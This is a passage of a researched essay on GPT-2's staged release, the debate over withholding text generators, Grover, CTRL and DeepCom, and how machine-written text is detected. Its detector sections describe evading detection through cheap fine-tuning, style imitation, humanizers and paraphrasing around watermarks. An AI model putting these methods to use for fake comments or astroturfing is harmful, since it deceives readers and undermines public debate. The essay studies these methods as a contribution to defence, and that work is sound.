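The premise about delay is sound, but their success doesn't show that everyone could easily rebuild GPT-2. They relied on another lab's published code and $50,000 worth of computing, and Leahy had failed with similar resources. Releasing the weights removed these obstacles for everyone else.

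OpenAI wrote in August that it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that nobody had yet publicly released a full-size model. Some labs were similarly cautious with their own models. According to Solaiman and colleagues, Hugging Face kept back some of its language models, and the developers of Grover released theirs in steps. AI21 Labs published only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator. Withholding GPT-2 thus worked for some time after others had rebuilt it, but only as long as all of them chose not to publish.

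### What the critics and defenders argued

The students had joined an argument that began with the announcement in February. Fortune (2025) recalled that some researchers suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI had briefed selected journalists in advance, and headlines soon described an AI too dangerous to release. According to The Next Web (2019), OpenAI replied that it had never been sure GPT-2 was dangerous and that it was worried about text generators in general. But in its email to journalists, OpenAI had combined these general worries with news of GPT-2.

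In *OpenAI's GPT-2* (Lowe, 2019), Ryan Lowe, a doctoral student and former OpenAI intern, considered the charge that OpenAI withheld the model for publicity. He conceded that OpenAI wanted press coverage, which could bring the non-profit more donations. He believed its stated reasons because he knew some of the people involved, but acknowledged that outsiders had to take them on trust. His better reply was that the risks deserved discussion whatever OpenAI's motives. Zelikman counted publicity as a benefit. He thought legislation against misuse needed public attention, and that a flat refusal to release the model would attract more of it than a delay.

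Researchers also resented that journalists had used the large model before they had. In February 2019, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, complained that OpenAI had published a list of general dangers without rigorously assessing them, and that independent researchers could not check them. The journalists had only a demo, so they could not leak the weights, but OpenAI could have offered researchers the same demo at equally little risk. It later gave four universities access, which met part of the complaint.

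Other critics thought there was little to fear. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked that every new human might also spread fake news and asked whether people should stop having babies. Hugh Zhang, an editor at the online magazine The Gradient, argued more seriously in its article *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019) that no published sample was good enough for direct misuse. He noted that GPT-2's famous story gave its unicorns first one horn and then four. He later corrected the article because he had linked to the wrong set of unselected samples, and the right ones were much closer in quality to the selected stories. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, answered the dismissive view in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019). He agreed that GPT-2 was mainly a larger version of an existing model,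 but thought the hard part of a technology is often showing that it can work at all.

Zhang mainly argued that secrecy is the wrong defence against deception, because a deceptive technology loses most of its power once people know about it. Governments have to restrict nuclear weapons because knowing about them doesn't protect anyone from fallout. But Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few people knew that photographs could be faked, whereas Photoshop has done little damage because everyone has heard of it. Zhang expected the public to become sceptical of machine-written text in the same way.

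Zelikman replied that people mostly use pictures to support what they say in words, so distrust of text would do more damage than distrust of photographs. He was especially worried about astroturfing, or faking popular support, because GPT-2 could produce any number of short, varied comments on any issue. Websites could verify every user, which would end anonymity, or people could listen only to those they already trusted, which would end open forums. Zhang's argument is therefore more convincing for fake news than for fake comments. Readers who know about fake news can check a story elsewhere, but knowing that some comments are fake doesn't show which ones are, and ignoring all comments means ignoring real people too.

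The harm to open science was harder to dispute. Zhang and EFF feared that other labs would copy OpenAI's secrecy. EFF pointed out that companies already had commercial reasons to withhold code and data, and that the expectation of openness helped counter them. Google had published its BERT language model less than half a year earlier, and much new research had already built on it. Lowe answered that OpenAI had released hundreds of unselected samples and had stated how many attempts each selected one took, which many papers omit. Zelikman wanted non-profit institutions to get the model under contract. Neither answer helped hobbyists or small firms. For GPT-2 itself, the harm was temporary, since all four versions were public by November.

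Defenders of the decision most often argued that the field should practise caution before a mistake could be catastrophic. Lowe proposed a workshop on publication standards and a safety checklist for researchers. Zelikman called GPT-2 a good "toy example" with real but limited consequences. The Next Web argued that this approach also did harm, because alarming headlines about a harmless system give the public and politicians a false picture of AI and make the media less credible.

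They also argued that society needed time to prepare. Howard compared GPT-2 to a software flaw. Whoever finds such a flaw is expected to warn those affected before publishing the details, and an attack without warning is called a "zero-day". EFF rejected the analogy because no software company could repair this flaw, and because security disclosure always ends in publication, whereas OpenAI had given no date. Zhang would have accepted a short delay with a fixed end. EFF was right about the missing date, and OpenAI's plan in May only partly fixed the problem. But a delay can be useful without a complete repair if defenders use it to test readers or build detectors.

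### What the delay bought

The day after the announcement, Howard guessed that another organisation would need at least a couple of months to copy GPT-2. He estimated that renting 80 GPUs for a month would cost about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. A buyer willing to wait ten months could train the model on eight GPUs for around $20,000. OpenGPT-2, a public copy, came out six months after the announcement.

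The delay mainly affected people who lacked the money or skills to rebuild the model. Howard thought serious misuse would most likely come from a foreign power, which could easily spend $100,000 on disinformation during an election. Withholding the weights would hardly hinder such a government, but it would keep the model from many people who might build defences. But releasing them would bring malicious use sooner, and Howard wrote that he did not know which was better.

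After August the delay achieved even less, because anyone could download OpenGPT-2, a model of the same size. OpenAI still held back its own full-size version until November to complete its example of a staged release. In November it reported no strong evidence of misuse, and OpenGPT-2 had then been public for more than two months. This is slight evidence that a full-size model did no immediate harm, subject to the same limits on what OpenAI could observe.

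In the 2024 retrospective, Clark suspected that the slow release had been partly self-defeating. He thought it provoked others to build and publish similar models, including OpenGPT-2, Grover and Salesforce's CTRL, and that an ordinary release would have led to fewer replications. The Brown students' subtitle, "We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too", fits this explanation. Grover fits it less well, since its developers also wanted to study how to detect fake news. But fewer replications would not have meant fewer copies in circulation, because an ordinary release would have given everyone the original on the first day.

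OpenAI's mistaken forecasts had made Clark, who had by then moved to the AI company Anthropic, wary of strict policies based on imagined risks, such as requiring a licence to develop AI. He was also wary because governments rarely give up powers once they have them. He still supported a 2019 recommendation that governments monitor what AI systems can do and how they affect society.

### How cheap GPT-2 became

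Clark also argued that falling costs would have made it impossible to withhold GPT-2 for long. He started from a public estimate that training it cost $50,000 in 2019 and calculated that the same training would cost about $250 in 2024. He doubled both figures to be cautious and still concluded that nobody can control a technology that becomes more than a hundred times cheaper in five years.

Later training runs support him. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy maintains nanochat, a small public program for training language models. Willison (2025) reported in *nanochat* that 12 hours of training on rented hardware, at about $24 an hour, produced a model slightly better than GPT-2. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy as saying that training the original GPT-2 took a week on 32 of Google's chips and cost about $43,000, and that by January 2026 he could match it in about three hours for $73.

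| Date | Cost of training a model of GPT-2's class | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $43,000–50,000 | Estimates by Karpathy, Howard and the Brown students |
| 2024 | $250–500 | Clark's rough calculation |
| October 2025 | about $290 | 12 hours at $24 an hour |
| January 2026 | $73 | 3.04 hours |
| March 2026 | about $40 | 1.65 hours, at the same hourly price |

The March time comes from RepoPilot, a site that summarises software projects. Some of the recent savings came from AI, since METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, lists nanochat among the projects that AI agents have sped up autonomously. A still lower cost, around $20, has circulated since Willison (2024) gave it in *GPT-2 five years later*. He did not specify which of GPT-2's four sizes he meant, so his figure is not comparable with the costs in the table.

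"GPT-2's class" here means scoring at least as high as GPT-2 on a combination of 22 tests of general ability. None of the runs included a test of how well the models write fake news. The prices also exclude the years of research, much of it public, that made training so efficient, and nobody could have trained a model that efficiently in 2019 at any price.

Karpathy calculated that the cost of training GPT-2 fell about 2.5-fold a year, which means it halved roughly every nine months, about the length of OpenAI's staged release. At that rate, a lab could not keep a model of fixed ability out of reach for more than a few years, even if no rival published a copy. But OpenAI was trying to gain only months, so the number of groups able and willing to publish a copy in 2019 mattered far more than the price in 2026.

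## Does releasing a fake-news generator help to detect fake news?

OpenAI held back GPT-2 for fear of fake news, but Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues argued in *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019) that publishing a generator was the best defence against it. They used threat modelling, a method from computer security in which defenders work out which attacks to expect and test their protection against them. They built Grover, a program that writes fake news articles, and found that it recognised its own articles better than any other program they tried did.

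### How Grover writes an article

GPT-2 continues whatever its user types, which gives the user little control over the result. A propagandist wants an article on a chosen subject and in a chosen style, complete with a headline and a byline. Grover therefore treats an article as five linked fields and models their joint probability:

P(domain, date, authors, headline, body)

The domain is the website that supposedly published the article, and it indirectly sets the style. Grover can generate any field from whichever others the user supplies. Suppose a user enters the New York Times's domain, a date and the headline "Link Found Between Vaccines and Autism". The program puts these fields in a fixed order, encloses each in its own start and end markers, and adds the marker that opens the body. Grover then writes one token at a time until it produces the marker that closes the body. It can then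 invent an author in the same way and replace the headline with one that better suits the article.

To train Grover, the researchers split each article's fields at random into two groups and had the model predict one group from the other. They also left out some fields at random so that Grover learned to work with incomplete information. The training data, RealNews, consisted of 120 gigabytes of articles from 5,000 news sites. Grover-Mega, the largest of three versions, has 1.5 billion parameters, as many as the full GPT-2.

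Reports of Grover-Mega's cost differ because they include different expenses. Zellers and colleagues trained it for two weeks on 256 chip cores at $0.30 per core-hour, which comes to about $25,000. Collecting the data cost another $10,000. The $35,000 also reported as the training cost matches the sum of the two.

### More trustworthy than the original propaganda

Zellers and colleagues asked Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to rate 100 articles of each of four kinds. They took real news from outlets such as Reuters and the Guardian, and propaganda from five websites, including Infowars and Natural News. Grover then generated a matching set for each from the articles' metadata. Three workers rated every article from 1 to 3 on its style, whether its content made sense, and its overall trustworthiness.

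Grover's imitations of mainstream news scored lower than the real articles. But its versions of the propaganda scored 2.42 for trustworthiness, compared with 2.19 for the originals, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019), raised a good objection to this result. The workers were asked whether an article read as if it came from a trustworthy source, which is largely a question about style. Rewriting an Infowars story by hand in the style of the New York Times might have raised its score just as much. The ratings therefore show that Grover could make propaganda look more respectable, but not that anyone believed its claims. The same reviewer noted that the propaganda sites seemed to come only from the political right. Grover's propaganda also matched its headlines slightly less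 well than the originals did, which matters to someone with a particular message to spread.

### Grover against its own articles

In the detection experiment, each detector was a program that read one article at a time and decided whether a person or Grover had written its body. The researchers assumed that a platform has plenty of real news but only a limited sample of an adversary's fakes, such as articles from a site it has just blocked. They trained each detector on 5,000 articles by Grover and 5,000 by people, and tested it on 8,000 others. Half the test articles were machine-written, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

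The paper's abstract puts the best existing detectors at 73 per cent and Grover at 92 per cent. The detailed results for articles by Grover-Mega are less flattering to both sides of that comparison:

| Detector | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Grover-Mega | 1.5 billion | 91.6% |
| Grover-Large | 355 million | 79.5% |
| GPT-2 | 355 million | 70.1% |
| BERT-Large | 340 million | 68.0% |
| FastText, a simple word-counting program | 11 million | 63.8% |

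Grover-Mega was more than four times as large as the largest model it was compared with. At equal size, Grover beat GPT-2 by about nine points, and Grover-Mega scored another twelve points higher. More than half of its advantage could therefore come from size rather than from any special ability to recognize its own output.

Grover had other advantages. It was trained on far more news than GPT-2, and the detector was an earlier copy of the generator, saved seven-eighths of the way through the same training run. One NeurIPS reviewer summed up the finding as "it takes a thief to catch a thief" and expected a GPT-2 trained on news to be best at detecting the articles it generated.

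In practice, a defender seldom has a near-copy of the adversary's model and thousands of its articles. When Zellers and colleagues trained the detector on only 16 to 256 articles by Grover-Mega, supplemented with articles by Grover-Large, its accuracy was around 78 per cent. Without the Grover-Large articles, accuracy stayed near 50 per cent. Grover recognised GPT-2's articles with 96 per cent accuracy without having trained on any.

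"Fake" in this experiment meant machine-written. Another reviewer complained that the paper conflated this with "untrue", since such a detector would flag an accurate summary written by software but not a lie written by a person. The researchers themselves said that people wrote most online disinformation in 2019.

### Why a generator leaves traces

A language model learns only from human text. When it generates an article, each slightly odd word it picks becomes part of the text it has to continue, and the oddities build up. Researchers call this exposure bias. Zellers and colleagues found that Grover's freely sampled articles became less like human writing, by Grover's own measure, as they got longer.

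Developers can limit this drift with nucleus sampling, which lets the model choose only from the most probable tokens. With a threshold p of 0.96, for example, the program keeps the likeliest tokens that together account for 96 per cent of the probability and discards the rest. The text improves, but now it never contains a word from the unlikely 4 per cent, whereas people use such words from time to time. If the model's probabilities match human habits, the chance that a person writes n tokens without using one of these words is

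pⁿ

Suppose each token a person writes has a probability p = 0.96 of being one the generator considers likely, independently of the others. The chance that a person writes a 500-token article with no unlikely tokens is then about one in 700 million, so their absence is almost proof that a machine wrote it. For a 40-token comment, the chance is about one in five, so the absence of unlikely tokens doesn't prove that a machine wrote it.

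To use this clue, a detector has to identify the words to which the generator would have given a low probability. Zellers and colleagues suggested that Grover was good at this because it ranked words in nearly the same way as the generator, while BERT ranked them differently. Detection was hardest when p was between 0.94 and 0.98, where the text did not drift far or lose too much variety.

### From 30 research teams to everyone

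In June 2019, the Grover team published its code and the two smaller models. Researchers had to apply for the largest model, Grover-Mega. The team checked each applicant and shared the model with more than 30 research groups. On 17 September, the team made Grover-Mega available to anyone, because other developers had by then released large models and it thought one more would do little harm. The team still required an application for the RealNews dataset.

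Rowan Zellers, a doctoral student and the paper's first author, defended the policy in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*. He thought the danger was limited because neither Grover nor GPT-2 could write news as well as people, and an adversary would need a lot of human labour to keep the articles on message. He also thought that a serious adversary could easily afford to train a larger model and probably wouldn't bother with Grover's weights. He argued that researchers need the weights to study attacks and build detectors, and that a restricted web page would either fail to stop misuse or get in the way of this work.

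Zellers was not satisfied with the process. Checking every applicant took a lot of time, and he admitted that his team had made the rules "in a completely unilateral way". Another group with a larger generator could set quite different rules.

His second and third reasons don't fit together well. If the dangerous adversary is one who trains a larger model, defenders need a detector that can catch text from models larger than itself. Against the larger Grover-Mega, the 355-million-parameter Grover was right about 80 per cent of the time and the smallest version 71 per cent. The team warned on its project page, *Grover* (2019), that the detector might perform worse in practice. The argument is more persuasive as a case for giving researchers a strong generator to experiment on, and the gated stage gave more than 30 groups about three months with it before its public release.

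### Salesforce makes the same argument for CTRL

The software company Salesforce released a still larger generator in September 2019, without first restricting access. *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) described a model with 1.63 billion parameters, the largest that anyone had made public. Users steer it with control codes, which are labels placed in front of the text. With no other prompt, the code for reviews produces an angry product review when followed by a rating of 1.0 and a delighted one when followed by 5.0. CTRL could so write fake reviews to order without the fine-tuning that GPT-2 required.

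Salesforce's *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation* defended releasing the model by comparing it to information security, where researchers need access to dangerous tools to learn how to guard against them. The company had experts at the Partnership on AI review the plan, and its researchers imagined possible misuses in advance. They published a code of conduct, which they acknowledged had no legal force, and asked users to email them about how they were using the model. Keskar and colleagues rejected a voluntary moratorium because history suggested that such self-restraint had not worked for technologies with many uses.

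Unlike the Grover team, Salesforce did not test whether releasing its text generator, CTRL, would help defenders. It only hoped that others would use the model for research on detection. CTRL could estimate which part of its training data a passage most resembled, but this does not identify who wrote the passage, and adding a full stop to a sentence could change the estimate.

### A better detector that wasn't a generator

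OpenAI soon had evidence that a model poorly suited to writing text could still detect generated text. In November 2019, Solaiman and colleagues reported on a detector based on RoBERTa, a Facebook model that reads a passage in both directions at once, which helps it classify text but makes it hard to use for writing. After fine-tuning on GPT-2's output, the detector recognised text from the full GPT-2 with about 95 per cent accuracy. It also consistently outperformed detectors of the same size based on GPT-2.

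This contradicts the Grover result only in part, because the two teams tested different texts and compared different models. They agree that a detector has to learn from examples of machine-written text. A lab can publish those examples without releasing the model's weights, which gives defenders much of what they need. OpenAI, for instance, published samples of the full GPT-2's writing six months before it released the model.

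Having a model's weights lets defenders generate the examples they want for training detectors, which was a real advantage in 2019. Solaiman and colleagues found that a detector trained on GPT-2 text drawn from the 40 most likely tokens at each step was about 99 per cent accurate on such text, but no better than chance on text sampled from the model's whole vocabulary. Training on text generated with nucleus sampling solved most of the problem. Defenders with the weights can try every sampling setting, although the lab could also publish samples that cover them.

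### Why 95 per cent is not enough for comments

OpenAI estimated in August 2019 that a detector in actual use would need to be 99.9 to 99.99 per cent accurate. Accuracy must be this high because most texts are genuine. If an agency receives 100,000 comments, of which 1,000 are machine-written, a detector that is 95 per cent accurate on both kinds will catch 950 machine-written comments but also flag 4,950 written by people, so about five out of six flagged comments will be genuine. A detector that is 99.9 per cent accurate will catch 999 and wrongly flag 99.

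Comments are also shorter than the texts on which OpenAI measured its 95 per cent accuracy. The RoBERTa detector needed about 100 tokens, or roughly 70 English words, to pass 90 per cent accuracy, and many comments are shorter. A simpler detector that OpenAI published lost about 15 percentage points of accuracy on texts of 500 characters, the length of a long paragraph.

Fine-tuning a generator makes its text harder to detect. When OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews but kept using the original model for detection, accuracy dropped to 76 per cent. Adelani and colleagues also ran an experiment on fake reviews, but accounts of its results conflict. According to Solaiman and colleagues, Grover detected GPT-2's Amazon reviews with 97 per cent accuracy, while *Detecting Cross-Modal Inconsistency to Defend Against Neural Fake News* (2020) reports that models such as Grover could not detect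 fake reviews accurately. Both descriptions could be fair, because 97 per cent was the best of several scores.

A weak detector can still expose a campaign. The Middlebury researchers found that Grover missed most of their fine-tuned extremist texts but almost never flagged a human one. If it flags even 1 or 2 per cent of a network's posts, investigators therefore have reason to suspect the network and can check internet addresses, posting times and links between accounts. This works for thousands of coordinated comments but not for deciding whether a particular citizen wrote a particular comment.

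### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

Detectors have improved greatly since then, but the 2019 ones have not kept up with newer generators. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, compared three commercial products with a RoBERTa detector trained on GPT-2's output. They matched 1,992 human passages from before 2020 with passages by each of four newer models. The results for Amazon reviews, which averaged about 80 words, are the most relevant to comments:

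| Detector | Human reviews flagged as AI | AI reviews missed, depending on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.5% | 0–0.5% |
| OriginalityAI | 1.7% | 0–1.6% |
| GPTZero | 2.4% | 0.5–5% |
| RoBERTa (trained on GPT-2) | 31% | 26–51% |

The RoBERTa detector flagged 78 per cent of the human-written news articles as machine-generated. Any help that GPT-2's release gave to the builders of such detectors had largely ended by 2025.

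The commercial scores are a best case, since Jabarian and Imas set each detector's threshold for each type of text using the same passages they tested it on. They found that Pangram still worked well on most passages of fewer than 50 words, but its two commercial rivals were unsuitable for them. When the newsletter platform Substack let readers scan posts and comments with Pangram in July 2026, it was more cautious and limited scans to those longer than 100 words, according to Net Influencer's *Substack Launches AI-Detection Tools With Pangram to Flag AI Generated Content* (2026). 404 Media reported that some writers still feared that a single false accusation could ruin their reputation.

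Detectors now seem to rarely flag longer human-written texts as AI-generated. Epoch AI, a research institute, tested detector versions from June 2026 on 495 human passages of about 500 words. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them, and Originality.ai flagged 4 per cent. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found no errors by Pangram or GPTZero on 200 human texts. These samples are too small to show that either product meets OpenAI's old standard. A detector that wrongly flags one human text in 200 would still have about an 8 per cent chance of making no errors on 495.

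The products also disagree more often than such results would suggest. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram and GPTZero on 1,000 newspaper articles, half of which Pangram had labelled as AI-written. They disagreed on 118 articles, 108 of which Pangram labelled as AI-written and GPTZero as human-written. Nobody knew for certain who had written the articles, so the comparison cannot show which detector was right.

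Detectors make different errors on text that is partly human. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged 64 to 80 per cent of scientific abstracts that people wrote and AI then lightly edited, while GPTZero flagged 38 to 49 per cent. Strictly speaking, the detectors were right that AI had been involved, but an agency that rejected comments on this basis would silence people who hold the views they submit and used AI to improve their grammar.

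People can make machine text harder to detect by asking the model to imitate a particular author. Epoch AI gave three leading models five passages by an author and asked for a new piece in the same style. The detectors missed 10 to 18 per cent of the results, compared with 1 per cent or less when the prompt did not ask for imitation. People can also use tools called humanizers, which rewrite machine text to disguise it. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram remained effective against one of them, StealthGPT, but in the 2026 study of abstracts, humanizers reduced detection almost to zero. The two studies used different texts and tools, and neither result is likely to last, since developers of both detectors and humanizers keep updating their software.

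Fine-tuning is the most serious problem for detecting short comments. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) had language models write tweets on 11 controversial subjects, including abortion and Brexit. They then fine-tuned the models on up to 2,000 real tweets. Fine-tuning cost between 3 cents and $26 per model. GPTZero was about 95 per cent accurate on tweets by the original GPT-4o and 49 per cent accurate after fine-tuning, no better than chance. Even a RoBERTa detector trained on the fine-tuned model's tweets reached only 72 per cent, down from 99.9 per cent for the original model.

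OpenAI keeps GPT-4o's weights secret, but that did not prevent this kind of disguise, because Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned the model through OpenAI's online service.

### What access to the weights still adds

Some detection methods need a model's probabilities, which anyone with the weights can calculate. GLTR (2019) shows readers how predictable each word is, and raised untrained people's accuracy at spotting generated text from 54 to 72 per cent. DetectGPT makes small changes to a passage and checks whether the model then gives it a lower probability, as tends to happen with the model's own text. Stanford HAI's *Human Writer or AI?* (2023) put DetectGPT's accuracy at up to 95 per cent.

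Detectors trained on large collections of examples have since outperformed these methods. Emi and Spero (2024), the founders of Pangram, reported that their trained classifier had less than a thirty-eighth of the error rate of methods such as DetectGPT and of leading commercial tools. The company was testing its own product, but later independent results support its main claim. Pangram detected all the plainly prompted texts in Epoch AI's test, which came from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The developers of all three models keep the weights secret, so defenders evidently did not need the weights to detect these texts.

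Watermarking actually works better if the developer keeps the weights. In one common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves before each token, and the sampling code slightly favours one half. A detector with the key counts how many of the n tokens come from the favoured half. If that number is g, the score is

z = (g − n/2) / (√n / 2)

which measures how far the count exceeds what chance would produce, in standard deviations. Suppose the watermark raises the favoured share from 50 to 70 per cent. A 500-token article then scores about 8.9, which practically never happens by accident. A 40-token comment scores about 2.5, which roughly one unmarked comment in a hundred would also reach. Paraphrasing the text with an unmarked model weakens the signal, and someone who has the weights can simply run them with sampling code that adds no watermark.

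Open weights still make research cheaper and easier to repeat, and what researchers learn from one model can carry over to another. Dawkins and colleagues trained detectors on tweets generated by two small open-weight Llama models from Meta, and the detectors recognised tweets generated by the original GPT-4o with 95 to 98 per cent accuracy. This is probably the best current evidence for Zellers's argument, although it supports having some good open models rather than releasing every new one.

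The benefit mostly disappears once an attacker fine-tunes a model in private. In tests by Dawkins and colleagues, the detector Fast-DetectGPT rated a fine-tuned Llama's tweet as more likely to be machine-written than a human's 80 per cent of the time when it had that exact model, but only 69 per cent of the time when it had the original Llama. Guessing would give 50 per cent. For the fine-tuned GPT-4o, a detector trained on the original's tweets was right 50.5 per cent of the time. To do better, defenders need the attacker's own version or a supply of its posts, and publishing the original weights gives them neither.

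## What happened when researchers published a system that writes news comments?

On 26 September 2019, nine days after the Grover team opened its largest model to everyone, four researchers from Beihang University in Beijing and Microsoft put a paper online about a program that writes comments on news articles. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Read, Attend and Comment*, named it DeepCom, short for "deep commenter". GPT-2 could write almost anything, but DeepCom wrote only news comments. Critics soon asked whether such a program had an honest use and why anyone had built it, whereas OpenAI's critics had mostly complained that it published too little.

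### How DeepCom finds something to comment on

People who comment on an article usually respond to one or two points in it. Yang and colleagues cite a story about FIFA's football rankings, on which one reader asked how Brazil could still be third and another remarked that England was now above Spain. Earlier comment generators either used only the headline or processed the whole article at once and picked up a lot of irrelevant detail. DeepCom divides the work between two neural networks.

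The reading network takes the article's title T and body B and selects a set of passages S. It first turns each word of the body into a list of numbers that also reflects the surrounding text and the title. For every word it then estimates the probability that a passage worth commenting on starts there, and for each likely start it estimates where the passage ends. The generation network writes the comment C from the title and the selected passages, one word at a time. Since many different selections could lead to the same comment, its probability is a sum over all of them:

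P(C | T, B) = Σ P(S | T, B) × P(C | S, T), summed over every possible S

Training is difficult because the examples don't mark the right passages. A news site shows which comments readers left under each article, but not which sentences provoked them. S is therefore a hidden variable, which the program has to infer. It can't try every possibility, because DeepCom handles up to 600 words of an article, and if each word may or may not start a passage, there are more than 10¹⁸⁰ combinations of starting points alone.

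The researchers got round this in two steps. They replaced the logarithm of the sum, which is awkward to optimise, with a quantity that can never exceed it:

Σ P(S | T, B) × log P(C | S, T) ≤ log P(C | T, B)

Suppose there are only two selections, each with a 50 per cent probability, and the real comment has a probability of 0.08 given one and 0.02 given the other. (These figures are invented, and real ones would be far smaller.) The comment's true probability is 0.05, and the lower bound corresponds to 0.04. If the reading network learns to choose the better selection 90 per cent of the time, the true probability rises to 0.074 and the bound to 0.070. Training that raises the bound therefore tends to raise the true probability too.

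The bound still contains the enormous sum, so the researchers estimated it by sampling. For each training example, the program draws one selection of passages at random and checks how well the generation network predicts the real comment from it. Training then makes the reading network more likely to choose those passages again if the prediction was better than expected for that article and comment, and less likely if it was worse.

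A single random draw gives a noisy training signal, so the researchers first trained both networks on rough selections, made up of phrases of up to six words that appeared in both an article and its comments, and sentences that closely matched a comment. The sampling stage then lengthened the average selection on the Chinese data from 2.6 to 11.6 words and raised the share of DeepCom's words that also occurred in real comments from 67 to 72 per cent. That share was 43 per cent when the researchers replaced the reading network with a simple keyword finder.

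### Better than recycled human comments

The Chinese training data, which other researchers had already published, consisted of 191,502 Tencent News articles with an average of 27 comments each. The DeepCom team collected the English data itself, from 152,355 Yahoo! News articles with about 21 comments each. Together the two sets contained more than eight million comments. When a Yahoo article had more than 30 comments, the team kept the 30 with the most upvotes, so the English data contained a larger share of popular comments.

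Three native speakers rated the output of DeepCom and six other programs on 500 test articles in each language. They gave a 5 to rich comments with new and relevant views, and a 4 to highly relevant comments with meaningful ideas. They gave a 3 to comments that would fit other articles just as well, a 2 to fluent but irrelevant comments, and a 1 to broken language or only emoji.

| | DeepCom | Best program that reused human comments | Best other generator |
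|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent, mean score | 3.58 | 2.57 | 2.26 |
| Tencent, share rated 4 or 5 | 63% | 11% | 13% |
| Yahoo, mean score | 3.35 | 2.86 | 2.74 |
| Yahoo, share rated 4 or 5 | 47% | 31% | 35% |

DeepCom's closest competitor looked for similar articles and reused a real comment from one of them. More than half of these comments scored a 2 because they were well written but about something else. DeepCom did better mainly because its comments were more relevant. On the Yahoo articles, however, the reused comments received the top score slightly more often than DeepCom's, 10.7 per cent of the time against 8 per cent.

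These ratings measure quality, which is only loosely related to the danger that worried critics. The researchers did not ask the raters whether a person or a program had written a comment, or whether it had changed their view of the story. The raters also did not score genuine comments on the same articles, so there is no human baseline. The scale may understate how well DeepCom could deceive, because a vague remark that would fit under any article gets only a 3, yet real comment sections are full of such remarks and few readers would find one suspicious.

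DeepCom also didn't let a propagandist choose which opinion a comment would express. Its user supplies only an article, and P(C | T, B) has no variable for the side the comment should take. In the tests, the program returned only the most likely comment it could find, so running it again on the same article would produce the same comment. To generate a thousand different comments opposing a new law, someone would have had to retrain it on comments from one side and make it choose its words more randomly, neither of which is difficult for a programmer with the code.

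### A fan of Luo Jin

The researchers' main example is a Chinese article about why the actress Tiffany Tang never appears in dramas set in the Qing dynasty. The article says, rather rudely, that the costumes don't suit her, and it names her role in the series *Chinese Paladin 3* as her most beautiful. The reading network selected passages including the name of the series, and DeepCom wrote, in the researchers' translation, "Tiffany Tang and Luo Jin are really good actors." The comment also singled out her role in *Chinese Paladin 3* for praise and called the series worth watching.

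The article does not mention Luo Jin, who was Tang's partner. The two names probably appeared together in other articles or comments used to train DeepCom. Yang and colleagues present the addition as a strength because the comment adds something the article lacks, as a knowledgeable fan might. But the program cannot check such additions, and another could be false. The comment also does not address the question in the headline.

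On the same article, the best of the other generators wrote "I have nothing to comment", and the program that reused human comments produced a remark about the film star Stephen Chow. DeepCom did less well with a Yahoo story about basketball players changing teams. It wrote that the Houston Rockets would "have a lot of fun in this series", which reads like a comment on a play-off report.

In the Chinese example, DeepCom generated a first-person comment about liking an actress. It writes this way because it learned from comments by people who did have favourites. Even an operator who labelled the comments as machine-generated would be publishing opinions that did not belong to anyone.

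### Two versions in five days

In the September version, Yang and colleagues proposed three uses: starting the comment section of a new website, livening up articles with few comments, and giving chatbots another skill. They did not mention misuse. They had a new version by 1 October.

| | 26 September | 1 October |
|---|---|---|
| How it introduces comment generation | "beneficial for real applications" | "a new testbed" for language generation |
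| Intended use | New websites, articles with few comments, chatbots | A chatbot whose comments carry a disclosure that they are automatic |
| Misuse | No mention | Feigned comments for "political manipulation or persuasion" |
| Code and Yahoo data | "available online" | No mention |

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, wrote on Twitter that the technique's "main uses seem to be trolling and disinformation". The Register's *This won't end well* quoted him and added that repressive governments could flood comment sections with propaganda, bots could provoke quarrels with real readers, and advertisers could post spam. Tom's Guide's *Microsoft's New AI Generates Believable Fake Comments For News Articles* criticized the proposal for new websites, arguing that only a fake news outlet would want to open with fake comments, since an honest publisher would not mislead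 readers about who else was there.

The new version is dated 1 October, a day before The Register published its article, so the revision was not a reply to that article. Criticism on Twitter or a journalist's request for comment may have prompted it. The Register then updated its story with the new passages and a statement from Microsoft. The company's spokesperson called the September version "a draft" and said the final one was on its way.

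That description is hard to accept in full, because the researchers thanked their anonymous reviewers in the supposed draft, and EMNLP-IJCNLP, a leading conference on language processing, had already accepted the paper. Either the reviewers had not raised the question of misuse or the researchers had not yet acted on it. The conference's November 2019 record of *Read, Attend and Comment* still includes the September abstract, with its claim about real applications.

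The new passages did not satisfy Vice, whose article *Microsoft Used Machine Learning to Make a Bot That Comments on News* complained that the researchers admitted the risks without explaining how they would prevent them. This was slightly unfair, since the researchers promised disclosure and wrote that deployed systems might need monitoring and filtering. But the research they cited on filtering concerns toxic comments, and a polite fake comment would pass such a filter. Their promise to disclose also bound only themselves, and as Vice pointed out, anyone who adapted the program could leave out the disclosure.

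Whitney Phillips, a Syracuse University researcher who studies internet trolls, told Vice that some risks don't occur to people who have never had to worry about them. In his newsletter *Highlights of EMNLP 2019, Ethics in NLP vol. 2, AI and Journalism*, the language researcher Sebastian Ruder named comment generation as one of two "dubious applications" at the conference, along with a program that predicts prison sentences from the charges. He complained that both teams had acknowledged ethical concerns only in passing.

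### Was the code ever public?

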